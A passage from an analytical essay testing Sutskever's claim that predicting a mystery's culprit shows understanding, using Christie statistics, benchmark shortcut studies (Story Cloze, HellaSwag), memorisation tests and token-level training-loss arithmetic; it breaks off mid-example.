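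The country-house finding could help a guesser, if it is true. With three female and three male suspects, each woman would have a 25 per cent chance of being guilty and each man about 8 per cent. That would save about 0.19 bits on average compared with treating all six as equally likely. But Taylor Herring does not say how many country-house novels the figure is based on. If there were four, 75 per cent would mean three female killers, and there would be about a 31 per cent chance of getting at least three even if killers were equally likely to be male or female. The panel looked for many patterns in 27 books, and the press release reports no test of the formula on other books.

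For *The Little Grey Cells*, a statistical article for the centenary of Christie's first novel, James Jackson recorded the gender and occupation of characters in 56 of her novels, and whether they were related to any of the victims. He left out the victims and recurring characters such as Poirot's friend Hastings. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds that a character is a murderer.

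The odds of being guilty were 2.13 times as high for relatives as for non-relatives with similar occupations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.8, assuming the usual convention. Wealthy and aristocratic characters were likelier to be guilty, and police officers were less likely. Gender made almost no difference, so if women are likelier culprits in country houses, men must be likelier culprits elsewhere. Jackson's results don't support Van Dine's ban on guilty servants. Servants, a category that includes secretaries, had 1.82 times the odds of characters with no obvious occupation, although the data are also consistent with no difference.

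Even knowing that some suspects are twice as likely to be guilty as others doesn't help much. Suppose two of six suspects are relatives of the victim, and each is 2.13 times as likely to be guilty as a non-relative. Each relative then has a 26 per cent chance of being guilty and each of the others 12 per cent. A reader who always named a relative would be right about one time in four, but using these probabilities instead of equal ones would reduce her uncertainty by only 0.1 bits on average.

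Jackson tested his model on one novel he had held back, *Lord Edgware Dies*. The model ranked the real murderer, Jane Wilkinson, second, behind Geraldine Marsh, whom Jackson describes as a child. One book can't settle much, and he concluded that the model could not really distinguish between characters. He had also tested many occupations one at a time, so one or two of the associations he found may be due to chance.

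Some of Christie's habits would not appear in data about jobs and families. Marc Alexander's thesis, *Cognitive-Linguistic Manipulation and Persuasion in Agatha Christie*, opens with the writer Charles Osborne's remark that the solution she persuades you to reject early on is very often the right one. A count of how often this is true would be more useful than the country-house figure, because the pattern points to a particular person.

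### How Christie hides the answer

Christie's prose may make the clues so hard to use that readers rely on her habits instead. In *Foregrounding, burying and plot construction*, Catherine Emmott and Marc Alexander (2014) describe how she emphasises unimportant things and "buries" important ones. An author can bury an object by mentioning it rarely, describing it vaguely or placing it beside something more striking. An author can also have an unreliable witness report it, or separate two facts that the reader needs to put together.

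In *Murder in the Mews*, Barbara Allen lies shot with a pistol in her right hand. Poirot studies the objects on her writing desk, and the chapter ends as he looks again at a flamboyant green quill pen. The quill is irrelevant, but the pen tray is a clue, since it is to the left of the blotter and Allen was left-handed. The watch on her right wrist is another clue, but Christie describes it as on "the wrist of the hand that held the pistol", more than two-thirds of a page after saying which hand that was. Later, Christie gives a smart attaché case its own sentence but puts a set of golf clubs, also left-handed, in the middle of a list.

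A reader who has learned these tricks can distrust the quill and look harder at the dull objects. The tricks are a surface cue, since they come from how Christie writes and not from the death itself. To solve the case, the reader still has to connect the tray and the watch with a wound on the left side of the head, and infer that somebody moved the pistol. Allen killed herself, and her friend made it look like murder. Van Dine's rules forbade that kind of ending, so a reader who trusted them would have excluded the right answer.

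In *Hallowe'en Party*, a witness describes at length how Mrs Drake seemed startled by something and dropped a large vase of flowers. The conversation turns to what she might have seen, and the reader is likely to forget that the water soaked her. She had drowned a girl in a bucket and needed an innocent reason to be wet. A reader who suspects anyone involved in a conspicuous accident could name Mrs Drake as the culprit without considering the water.

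Emmott and Alexander support their account with psychological research on what readers notice, but their evidence from Christie consists of passages they chose and analysed closely. They don't measure how many readers the passages fool.

Good measurements of how often people solve whole novels are hard to find. Van Dine says clever readers often do but gives no figure. The volunteers in Wagner and colleagues' experiment read short stories and chose from four listed names, so their scores are weak evidence about whole novels. Hapgood's *Self-esteem and Murder Mystery Resolutions* (2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 84 people read a short mystery with two suspects. The experimenters measured enjoyment, varying the ending so that it confirmed some readers' suspicions and surprised others. A success rate from such a design would partly depend on which ending each reader received.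 Even an accurate success rate would not show whether people had used the clues or the author's habits.

### Choosing an ending without reading the story

The best-documented case of a system finding the right ending while ignoring the plot comes from research on much shorter stories. Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced the Story Cloze test in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), in which a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. In one example, Ramona is unhappy at work, fails to get a raise and arranges an interview elsewhere. In the right ending she gets the new job at a higher salary, and in the wrong one she no longer has a reason to change jobs.

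The designers had the same person write both endings for each story, so that differences between authors could not give away the answer. Three other people then judged each completed story, and the designers kept 3,742 cases on which the judges agreed. People scored 100 per cent on the final test, while simple programs did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. It looked as though a system would have to understand the stories to do well.

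A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4 per cent with a program that was not given the first four sentences. The program was a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of each ending, such as its length and short sequences of words and letters. It learned the weights from endings labelled right or wrong. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, used fewer pronouns, more often began with a name and contained more negative words, such as "hates". People apparently write differently when asked to write a wrong ending.

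Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on complete stories and gave it the context. Picking the ending with the higher probability after the story scored only 55 per cent. Dividing that probability by the ending's probability without the story raised the score to 67.7 per cent, because the division favours endings that the story makes more likely over endings that are likely in any story. Adding the language model's probabilities to the style features gave 75.2 per cent, so the context contributed fairly little to the best result at the time.

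Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, then rebuilt the test. They asked people to turn a sensible final sentence into a senseless one of similar length, without just inserting "not". Their classifier, which was given only the endings, scored 71.5 per cent on the old test and 64.4 per cent on the new one. The leading system fell from 77.6 to 60.8 per cent, although it was designed to track events and topics through the story. It had probably owed much of its earlier success to the same flaws in the test.

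The new test only partly fixed the problem. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports a later model that, given only the endings, scored 80.6 per cent on the old test and 69.1 per cent on the new one. Given the whole story, it scored 90.1 and 82.0 per cent. It made more use of both the story and the endings than the 2017 systems had.

The problem also affects tests that developers still use. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most sensible of four continuations of a text, three of which were written by an early language model. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that about 68 per cent of models' answers stayed the same when they removed the text or replaced it with filler. Some of the unchanged answers were wrong, but accuracy without the text was still well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The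 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 answered 64 per cent of questions correctly both with and without the text, and another 23 per cent only with it.

These results show that a model can do well on an apparently careful test of story understanding by much simpler means. They don't show that a model could guess the culprit in a detective novel the same way, because a published novel has no deliberately bad ending for a classifier to detect. But the author does write about the guilty character under different constraints from the innocent ones. Under Knox's first rule, for example, a fair author never reveals the culprit's thoughts, so any character whose thoughts the reader follows must be innocent. A model trained on whole novels could learn this pattern, because the endings reveal who is guilty.

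### What the conventions leave unsolved

An author who wants to surprise readers has good reason to break any pattern those readers have noticed. Van Dine banned guilty servants because they made "a too easy solution", and he listed ten devices that writers had used too often. Knox banned Chinese characters. The Open University connects this rule with the racist habit, among authors such as Sax Rohmer, of casting people of Asian origin as villains. A reader who knew that habit could have picked the villain by ethnicity alone. Writers now break the rules for fun. SleuthSayers' *Breaking a Writing Rule to Humorous Effect* (2025) describes one anthology in which every story breaks one of Knox's rules and another that does the same with Van Dine's.

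This argument works well against a reader with a fixed list of rules, but less well against a language model, which can learn how habits vary by decade and author, including the habit of breaking rules. Anyone who knows the premise of those anthologies should suspect the detective more than usual. Conventions would be useless only if authors distributed guilt so evenly that nothing about a suspect except the clues correlated with it. Christie may have come fairly close for gender and occupation, but formulaic writers probably don't.

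Knowing a genre is itself a kind of understanding, and some conventions require more of it than others. A model that suspects the person the police cleared early on has to track who came under suspicion and why the police changed their minds. A model that favours relatives has to work out the family tree, which Jackson did by hand before giving his model any data. The Story Cloze classifier did not have to do anything like this. But even these conventions require a model to understand only how authors arrange a story and enough of the plot to apply the pattern. It could still name the doctor as the culprit when a change in the porter's remark about the train has restored his alibi. Genre knowledge therefore supports only a small part of Sutskever's claim.

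The weakness of the known conventions also supports Sutskever's argument. Narrowing six equally likely suspects to three provides one bit of information. The country-house pattern would provide about a fifth of a bit even if it were reliable, and family relationship provides about a tenth. If a model regularly gave the culprit most of the probability among six suspects in unfamiliar Christie novels, these conventions could not explain its success. It might still be using patterns that nobody has catalogued, since the Christie studies considered only a handful of features and the Story Cloze designers wrongly thought they had removed the shortcuts from their test. In more formulaic fiction, the conventions could be much stronger, and a model might reach Sutskever's shortlist of two or three names while knowing very little about the crime.

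## Could the name come from the final pages or from memory?

A model may be able to name the culprit without using genre conventions or any of the earlier clues. The detective often explains most of the case aloud before giving the name, so the model may only have to follow the explanation. It may also have learned the ending in training, from the book itself or from a website that reveals it.

### What Poirot says before he names the murderer

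Sutskever's scene, in which the detective gathers everyone together, closely resembles the end of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. In Project Gutenberg's free e-book of the novel, Poirot invites the suspects to his house and reads out a list of seven names: Ackroyd's sister-in-law, her daughter Flora, Major Blunt, the secretary Geoffrey Raymond, the maid Ursula Bourne, the housekeeper Miss Russell and the butler Parker. Dr Sheppard, the narrator and murderer, is in the room but isn't on the list. Ackroyd's missing stepson, Ralph Paton, then appears in the doorway.

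At the end of chapter XXIV, Poirot says that the real criminal must confess to save Paton, and that the murderer is in the room. That leaves eight people, including Sheppard. Poirot sends the others home, keeps Sheppard behind and takes him through the case.

Before Poirot gives any arguments, both men call the murderer "he". Taken literally, the pronoun eliminates the four women. This is weak evidence, because writers in the 1920s also used "he" for a person of unknown sex, but the murderer is in fact a man. The four remaining men are the same four who, Poirot then explains, were at the scene before the police.

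| What Poirot has said so far | Who remains | Log loss if they are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Paton is innocent, and the murderer is in the room | Eight people | 3 bits |
| The murderer made sure of being there when the body was discovered | Sheppard, Parker, Blunt, Raymond | 2 bits |
| Parker is innocent | Sheppard, Blunt, Raymond | 1.58 bits |
| The murderer had a bag, and was alone in the study while Parker telephoned | Sheppard | Close to 0 |

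The sentence that names Sheppard begins with a long description of the murderer. He had been at the Three Boars inn that day, knew that Ackroyd had bought a dictaphone, understood machines, could have taken the dagger and was carrying something like "a black bag". Doctors carry black bags, and only one of the three remaining men is a doctor. A model given the earlier chapters can also use the fact that Sheppard sent Parker to telephone and stayed with the body.

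The title "Dr." identifies the murderer before the name "Sheppard" appears, because Poirot refers to other suspects as "Major Blunt" and "Mr. Raymond". The surname then adds almost no information, so even a poor model would do well if researchers measured log loss on the surname alone.

Suppose a model gives Sheppard a probability of 1/8 at the end of chapter XXIV and 0.9 just before Poirot names him. Its loss on the name falls from 3 bits to 0.15 because it uses Poirot's explanation. This does take some understanding, since chapter XXV doesn't mention Sheppard by name until the last line and Poirot includes him among the four men only as "yourself", so the model has to identify the narrator. But Poirot has already worked out why somebody moved the chair, what it was hiding and why the murderer needed a telephone call. A model given only chapters XXIV and XXV might well name Sheppard too.

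The final pages can also mislead. Just before Poirot reads out his list, he says that the number is complete, so a model that relied on the list would exclude the murderer. But Poirot also remarks often on the doctor's reticence as a narrator, and a model that gave the list less weight might use those remarks as a clue.

### The horse in "Silver Blaze"

Unlike *Ackroyd*, where the explanation comes first, Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" gives the name before the explanation (published online as University of South Florida's *Adventure 1 Silver Blaze*). The racehorse Silver Blaze has disappeared, and his trainer, John Straker, is dead on the moor. Sherlock Holmes finds the horse and lets him race in disguise. After the horse wins, his owner, Colonel Ross, says Holmes would do him a greater service by catching Straker's murderer.

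Holmes replies that he has already done so. The Colonel asks where "he" is, and Holmes says the murderer is with him now. The Colonel flushes angrily, which might look like guilt, but Holmes assures him that he isn't a suspect. Holmes then says the murderer is standing right behind the Colonel, steps past him and lays a hand on "the glossy neck of the thoroughbred". The Colonel and Dr Watson, the narrator, only then cry out "The horse!"

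A model can predict "horse" at that point without solving the mystery, because the text has already used the word "thoroughbred". Even before that, "glossy neck" made the answer almost clear, since few writers would describe a man's neck as glossy. A model that had not identified the horse as a suspect would therefore incur much of its loss on "glossy" and "neck", and its loss on "horse" could be tiny.

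A reader could even get the answer a sentence earlier by keeping track of who is present. The narration has placed Holmes, Watson, the Colonel and the horse together in the enclosure. Once Holmes clears the Colonel, the only candidates are Watson, a stranger nobody has mentioned, and the horse. The pronouns don't rule out the horse, because Holmes has just used "him" for the horse too. The reader has to be willing to suspect an animal, but doesn't need any evidence about how Straker died.

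Turning pale is a less reliable cue. Earlier in the story, Holmes speaks privately to a rival trainer, Silas Brown, who comes out "ashy pale" with shaking hands. Brown has hidden the horse but hasn't killed anyone. In another Holmes story, "A Case of Identity", James Windibank turns white when Holmes announces that he has caught his man, and Windibank is the culprit. A model could learn that pale characters usually have something to hide, but it would still have to work out what each one is hiding.

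### Stopping the story earlier

A harder test is to stop the story before the detective starts explaining. In "Silver Blaze", a good place to stop would be the end of Holmes's visit to Dartmoor, just after he remarks on the dog that did nothing in the night. By then the reader knows that Straker was holding a delicate surgical knife, that he had another man's bill for an expensive dress, that three sheep had recently gone lame, and that Holmes found a half-burned match in the mud.

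To predict the horse from there, a model would have to infer that the dog kept quiet because it knew the visitor, and therefore that Straker took the horse out himself. It would also have to infer that he meant to lame the horse with a small cut, that he had practised on the sheep, and that the horse kicked him. Holmes doesn't explain any of this until after the race. A model that worked this out without already knowing the story would be doing roughly what Sutskever had in mind.

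The end of chapter XXIV would be a reasonable place to cut off *Ackroyd*. By then Poirot has revealed that Ackroyd owned a dictaphone and has argued that the voice people heard at half past nine was dictating a letter. The reader still has to realise that the machine could have been playing Ackroyd's voice after his death. Nobody found the machine afterwards, so somebody must have taken it away. The telephone call gave Sheppard a reason to come back for it, and he could carry it in his bag.

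If experimenters stop the story earlier, the next word is no longer a name, so they have to ask the model who did it, or let it continue the story several times and count how often each character turns out to be the culprit, as Wagner and colleagues did with their generated stories. They may also stop before the author has supplied a decisive clue. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood the story, but a right answer is stronger evidence of understanding than it would be just before the name.

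### Recalling the book

Stopping the story earlier doesn't help if the model learned the ending in training. LitCharts' *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, an online study guide, states that Poirot has accused Sheppard of the murder. Another page, LitCharts' *Dr. James Sheppard Quotes in The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, reprints Poirot's long description of the murderer and the name that follows it. A model trained on that page could learn to supply the name after the description without being trained on the novel.

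A correct answer may provide no evidence of understanding if the model has memorised the book's ending. Suppose a model that understands mysteries names the culprit in three out of four unfamiliar books, and a model that doesn't understand them does so in one out of four. A correct answer on an unfamiliar book then triples the odds that the model understands mysteries. But if both models have memorised a book's ending and each would name the culprit 98 times out of 100, a correct answer on that book doesn't change the odds.

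In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) devised the name cloze test to find out which books a model has memorized. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, and replaced that name with a blank. One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family going to the farm with baskets of seed yams. GPT-4 correctly filled in "Okonkwo".

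Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the earlier model behind ChatGPT on 571 works of fiction, with 100 passages from each. The passages contain very little information about the names missing from them. One of the researchers tried the test using only the text of each passage and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time.

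GPT-4 filled in 98 per cent of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 72 per cent in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and 59 per cent in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The earlier model scored 11 and 13 per cent on the two Holmes books. On a sample of genre mysteries and crime novels, most probably less famous, GPT-4 averaged 2.9 per cent.

The Holmes scores may overstate how much exact text GPT-4 had stored, because a model that recognises Watson's narration can answer "Holmes" and often be right. But this hardly matters when testing whether a model can name the culprit, since recognising the story may be enough to recall who did it.

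The low average for genre mysteries is also weak evidence that a model doesn't already know the culprit. The name cloze test uses random passages, which a model is unlikely to know unless it has seen much of the book, but any review or plot summary might name the culprit. A model could get every blank in a novel wrong and still have learned who did it from one web page.

Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on books whose text appeared more often on the web. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's performance and the number of Google results was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. For later books it was 0.37. When they searched for exact ten-word strings from copyrighted books, many of the results came from reviews, quotation pages and study guides, including LitCharts.

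They also showed how memory can improve performance on a task that looks like inference. They gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. A reader can estimate this from the passage's vocabulary and the technology it mentions. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. It had probably recognised the passages from the familiar books and recalled the dates.

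Memory of famous books can also cause mistakes in other books. When either model filled in a blank wrongly, it was more likely to guess a name associated with books it had memorised than one associated with other books. In an unfamiliar mystery, a model may therefore wrongly assign some probability to characters from a better-known one.

Those models are now several generations old, but *OWL* (2025), a study of how models recall literature across languages, found a similar difference between famous and obscure books. Models did well on the name cloze test for well-known titles such as *Of Mice and Men*, while their accuracy on lesser-known works was close to zero.

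### A test inspired by Sutskever

*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tests whether models can identify culprits in mysteries that are out of copyright, ranging from Holmes stories to novels by Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. Gupta credits Sutskever's conversation with Huang as the inspiration. He ran each question ten times and scored only the most common answer. GPT-4-turbo identified 83.5 per cent of the culprits, GPT-4o 82.7 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1 per cent.

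The models may have read the culprits' names in the endings instead of working them out from the clues, so these scores may not support Sutskever's argument. Gupta describes the task as identifying the perpetrator after reading the story, and does not mention stopping before the solution. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes each entry as the full text or an excerpt, and does not mention removing endings either.

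The longest text has 1.13 million characters, or about 280,000 tokens at a typical four characters per token. That is more than twice GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens, so GPT-4o can't have read the whole book at once. The Holmes stories would have fitted easily, including their endings. If Gupta gave the models the stories as they appear in the dataset, much of the test measured whether the models could find a name the detective had already announced.

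Some of the books are odd choices for a test of detection. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, the reader sees Raskolnikov commit the murders in the first of six parts. The list also includes *The Insidious Dr. Fu Manchu*, which has the villain's name in its title. "Silver Blaze" appears twice, and Gupta lists John Straker, the dead trainer, as the culprit. Straker did plan to injure the horse, but a model that named the horse as Straker's killer, as Holmes does, would not match the answer key.

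Gupta writes that the models have probably already learned who the culprits are. To test this, Gupta made four altered versions of each story. One shuffles the characters' names, and the others replace them with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. A model that had only memorised "James Windibank" would then give a name that no longer belonged to the culprit.

Accuracy fell noticeably when the names were shuffled, so remembered names may have contributed to the original scores. But some of the drop may be because the shuffled stories are confusing to read. The new names come from the same story, and in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, Watson visits "my friend Mary Baker", who is Holmes.

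The effect of the famous names is even less clear. Gupta's abstract says that accuracy falls with some substitutions, "particularly those with wide recognition". The results section says that accuracy increased with the *Harry Potter*, Hollywood and Bollywood names, and suggests that familiar names help. The increase is probably relative to the shuffled version, because the same section reports the highest accuracy for the original stories. If so, the famous names would still have lowered accuracy less than the shuffled ones, which is the opposite of what the abstract implies.

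Many of the supposedly famous names aren't names. The *Harry Potter* version of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* renames Sherlock Holmes "Platform Beasts", and the murderer in *Crime and Punishment* becomes "Them Umbridge". The program seems to have combined words from the *Harry Potter* books without checking whether they belonged to a character. We therefore can't learn much from the results about how models respond to names like Harry or Hermione.

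The altered stories also keep many recognisable details. *The Hound of the Baskervilles* keeps its title and Conan Doyle's name, and "The Final Problem" keeps its famous opening sentence. The thief in the shuffled version of "The Blue Carbuncle" is "Windigate Ryder", who has the same surname as Conan Doyle's thief, James Ryder. A model that has memorised the original story can match the altered text to it, then use the culprit's role to find that character's new name.

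One of Gupta's results suggests that the models were reading the texts. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell steeply as the stories got longer, while the two larger models declined only slightly. A longer book shouldn't make the culprit harder to remember, but it might make the culprit harder to find in the text. However, the shorter texts are mostly Holmes stories, which are also among the most widely discussed, so memory could explain part of the pattern.

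### Mysteries the model cannot have met

The best way to rule out memorisation is to use mysteries that were unpublished when the model was trained. Changing the names in an old book isn't enough, because the plot remains recognisable. The training data must also exclude early drafts, reviews and summaries, which can contain the solution even if the book is missing.

If a model regularly names the culprit in new mysteries, it can't be remembering the answers, so Sutskever's example should be limited to them. Researchers have also tried models on short or newly written cases. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), for example, uses cases adapted from a detective board game. But even in a new book, the detective may explain the solution before naming the culprit. To rule out both memory and this explanation, experimenters need an unpublished mystery and must stop the text before the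 explanation begins.

A model that has memorised *Ackroyd* may still understand it. Someone who has heard that the doctor did it can still follow how the chair and the dictaphone fit into the plot, and may even notice more clues than a first-time reader. But asking that person to name the murderer wouldn't reveal whether they had understood the story.

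## Does training reward solving the mystery when such words are so rare?

A base model that can solve an unpublished mystery must have learned to do so by predicting other texts. The likelihood of this depends on how much the skill improves the model's predictions. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and the murderer's name contributes very little to that average.

### What one name is worth

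With six suspects, a model that can't tell who did it gives each a probability of 1/6 and has a loss of 2.58 bits on the word that names the culprit. A model that has worked out the answer and gives the culprit a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.51 bits, which is 2.07 bits lower.

The model saves that much only when its favourite suspect is guilty. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the favourite is innocent in three books out of ten. In those books, if the model spread the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other five suspects, it gave the real culprit a probability of only 0.06. It then loses 4.06 bits, more than it would have lost by guessing. Over many books, it saves an average of about 1 bit per book.

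To use round numbers for illustration, suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and the model's loss averages 3 bits per token. The loss over the whole book is then 300,000 bits, and the 2.07-bit reduction on the name is about 7 parts in a million of that. Lowering the loss on every token by 0.00002 bits would help as much. And most training text isn't detective fiction. If one training token in 10,000 came from detective novels, the reduction would be about 7 parts in ten billion of the total loss.

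Later mentions of the culprit's name add little to the reward for solving the mystery. Once the detective has named the doctor, a model that had given the doctor almost no probability can copy the name from the preceding text as easily as one that had solved the case.

Training still teaches the model to predict the culprit's name, even though the name accounts for a small share of the loss. After each batch of text, training raises the score of every token that should have come next, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it. A culprit's name with a probability of 1/6 gets a push of 0.83, while a comma with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. Most of the 100,000 tokens get a small push like the comma's.

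But many other words are at least as hard to predict as the culprit's name. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the losses of the Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits contributed most to the average. The culprit's name, at 2.58 bits, would have a lower loss than those tokens.

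### Clues outside the window

When a model predicts a name badly, training can also change how the model processes the earlier words, but only those inside the context window. Sutskever said on Clearer Thinking that GPT-3's window held about 2,000 words, which is less than 3 per cent of a 100,000-token novel (about 75,000 words).

During GPT-3's training, the last page of a novel and a clue in chapter four, such as a porter's complaint, were therefore never in the window together. GPT-3 could learn from the last pages how to follow a detective's explanation or how authors phrase a revelation, but it could not learn from a full-length novel how to connect an early clue with the culprit. Even a typical Sherlock Holmes story is several times longer than the window. Sutskever used the detective novel to explain GPT-3's abilities, but its training did not include the task he described.

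Windows have grown enormously since then, but models still do most of their learning on short sequences, because long ones take more computing power. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually train a model on short sequences first, then continue on longer ones, often only briefly. The research model in *RWKV-X* (2025) received 1 billion tokens of this later training, in sequences of 64,000 tokens. Some leading models receive on the order of a trillion, according to Qiao and colleagues. If such a model trained on an illustrative total of 15 trillion tokens, the long sequences would make up about 7 per cent.

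Even a long training sequence may be too short to hold a novel. The largest model that Qiao and colleagues trained, with 1.2 billion parameters, first learned from about 370 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000. In their longest run, it then trained on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, each long enough for a complete short story but only a third of our novel. Finally, they used 2.1 billion tokens to extend its window to 128,000 tokens, enough for the whole book. Sequences of that length therefore made up less than half of one per cent of its training tokens, and some of them may have been computer code or official reports rather than fiction.

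A model may not need to practise at full length, though. Qiao and colleagues took versions of their model that had received different amounts of training at 32,000 tokens and gave them all the same extension to 128,000. The versions with more training at 32,000 generally did better at 128,000. So a model might learn from short stories how to use distant clues, then apply the skill to novels. But the tests mostly required the model to find information planted in a long text, which is easier than realising that the porter's remark breaks an alibi. Much of the improvement at 32,000 tokens also came from tasks like these.

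### How many words depend on distant text?

If the early chapters helped to predict many words, training would reward their use often. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, devised a way to find such words. They gave a language model a government report and recorded the probability of each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last few thousand tokens. They called a token a key token if it passed two tests:

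- The full text made it more than 7.4 times as probable as the short text did.
- Its probability with the full text was more than 0.135, which excludes words that are hard to predict anyway.

(In their notation the thresholds are 2 and −2, the natural logarithms of 7.4 and 0.135.) Fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens passed the first test. Later researchers who applied both tests found even fewer key tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports 3,920 in 49 documents of up to 32,768 tokens each, an average of 80 per document. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out long documents with fewer than ten key tokens because they gave unstable results.

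The culprit's name could not be a key token in our example. If the last few thousand tokens leave six suspects equally likely, a model that becomes certain of the culprit makes the name only six times as probable, which is below the threshold of 7.4. Those tokens also usually include the detective's explanation, so the early chapters add even less. The words that pass the threshold are probably often ones that a model can copy, such as an unusual name or a figure from many pages back. In a test that Fang and colleagues used to check their method, the key token was a number that the model had to look up in a long list.

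Fang and colleagues also found that average loss is a poor guide to how well models use long texts. They compared several models' scores on LongBench, a set of tasks involving long documents, with their perplexity, which is average loss on a different scale. The correlation was only −0.18. When they calculated perplexity from the key tokens alone, it was −0.96, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with a higher score. A model can evidently get better at predicting text in general without getting better at using what it read much earlier in a text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly criticizes predicting models' abilities from average loss, because the average hides changes in the losses on individual tokens.

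Developers can correct for this by giving some tokens more weight in training. Fang and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of its probability given a long text to its probability given a short one, up to a maximum of 5. They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using library books cut into sequences of 32,000 tokens. After 200 training steps, the model answered 46 per cent of the look-up questions correctly, compared with 24 per cent after ordinary training. The gain was smaller on LongBench, a broader test, where it scored 28.2 against 26.9. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) tested several weighting schemes and also found that unequal weights improve the use of long texts.

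These gains suggest that ordinary training rewards attention to distant text less than it could. In our example, Fang and colleagues' formula would give the culprit's name a weight of 4.2 (0.7 divided by 1/6). If other tokens kept a weight of about 1, the saving on the name would rise from 7 to 29 parts in a million.

Distant text affects more tokens if small improvements count too. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measured the effect of doubling the preceding text that models received, for lengths from 2,000 tokens upwards. In almost all cases, more than 40 per cent of tokens became easier to predict, and fewer became harder. Key tokens can still be rare, since a few words may gain a lot from distant text while many gain a little. The early chapters of a novel certainly help a model predict the novel's vocabulary and how its characters speak, but it is less clear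 whether they also make the model keep track of who is guilty.

### Skills that other texts reward

A defender of Sutskever's argument can reply that a model can learn the skills needed to solve mysteries from other kinds of text. A good detective keeps track of what people wanted, what they knew and where they were. These skills also help to predict court reports, biographies, family quarrels and committee minutes. The blog post *Some intuitions about large language models* describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning" because this one simple task requires so many different abilities.

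Training could easily reward a shared skill more than it rewards predicting the culprit's name. Suppose keeping track of what people know and where they go helps with one token in a hundred and saves 0.01 bits each time. Over 100,000 tokens of any text, this saves 10 bits, nearly five times what the model can save on the culprit's name in a mystery of that length.

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why frequency matters so much. In this model, a network's abilities consist of separate skills, or quanta, that it either has or lacks. A network trained on text learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, with the *k*-th skill useful in proportion to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, where α is positive. Each skill makes a sudden difference when learned, but the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

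They first demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each network received a string of 100 ones and zeros, along with a code indicating which of 500 problems to solve. Each problem was to decide whether three particular positions in the string contained an odd or an even number of ones. Some problems were much more frequent than others, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. They learned each problem fairly abruptly, while the average loss declined gradually.

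In real text, Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found only a few tokens whose loss dropped suddenly at a particular size. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. If their theory is right, most predictions draw on several skills, each of which improves them a little. The culprit's name would presumably be such a word, so a model could get better at predicting it with each relevant skill it learned from other text. But the loss curves don't show which skills are involved, or whether a skill learned from court reports would help with a whodunit.

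Qiao and colleagues provide some evidence that learning to predict long documents also helps a model with other tasks. They took versions of their model that had trained on different amounts of long text and gave them all the same further training as search assistants and tool users. The versions that had trained on more long text generally did better at these jobs, although the scores fluctuated. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to draw conclusions from scattered facts, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model might be too small to do so.

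Skills learned from other texts are also harder to transfer to mysteries because mystery writers try to mislead the reader. In a biography or a committee's minutes, a doctor who says that he came on the 9.20 train nearly always did. Learning to predict those texts well means learning to believe such statements and to treat whatever the writer emphasises as important, and mystery writers exploit both habits. Skills learned from ordinary prose could therefore produce the gullible reader that Wagner and colleagues describe, who can follow the timetable but never thinks of checking it. The model would need to learn to doubt such statements from texts in which people lie, and these are a smaller part of the training data.

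### A culprit who shapes the whole book

Another reply is that the culprit's identity affects many words before the detective announces it. The author knows from the beginning who did it, and this may influence how the doctor answers a question or whether the narrator describes his thoughts. A model that represents the doctor as the likely culprit can predict all of those words a little better.

A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a book has two equally likely suspects, the doctor and the niece, and 20 places where the author chooses between two words. At each place, the author chooses the first word with probability 0.9 if the doctor is guilty, and the second word with probability 0.9 if the niece is. Each choice is therefore a 90 per cent reliable cue to the culprit.

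A model that doesn't use the culprit's identity assigns both words equal probability, so it loses 1 bit at each cue, or 20 bits in all.

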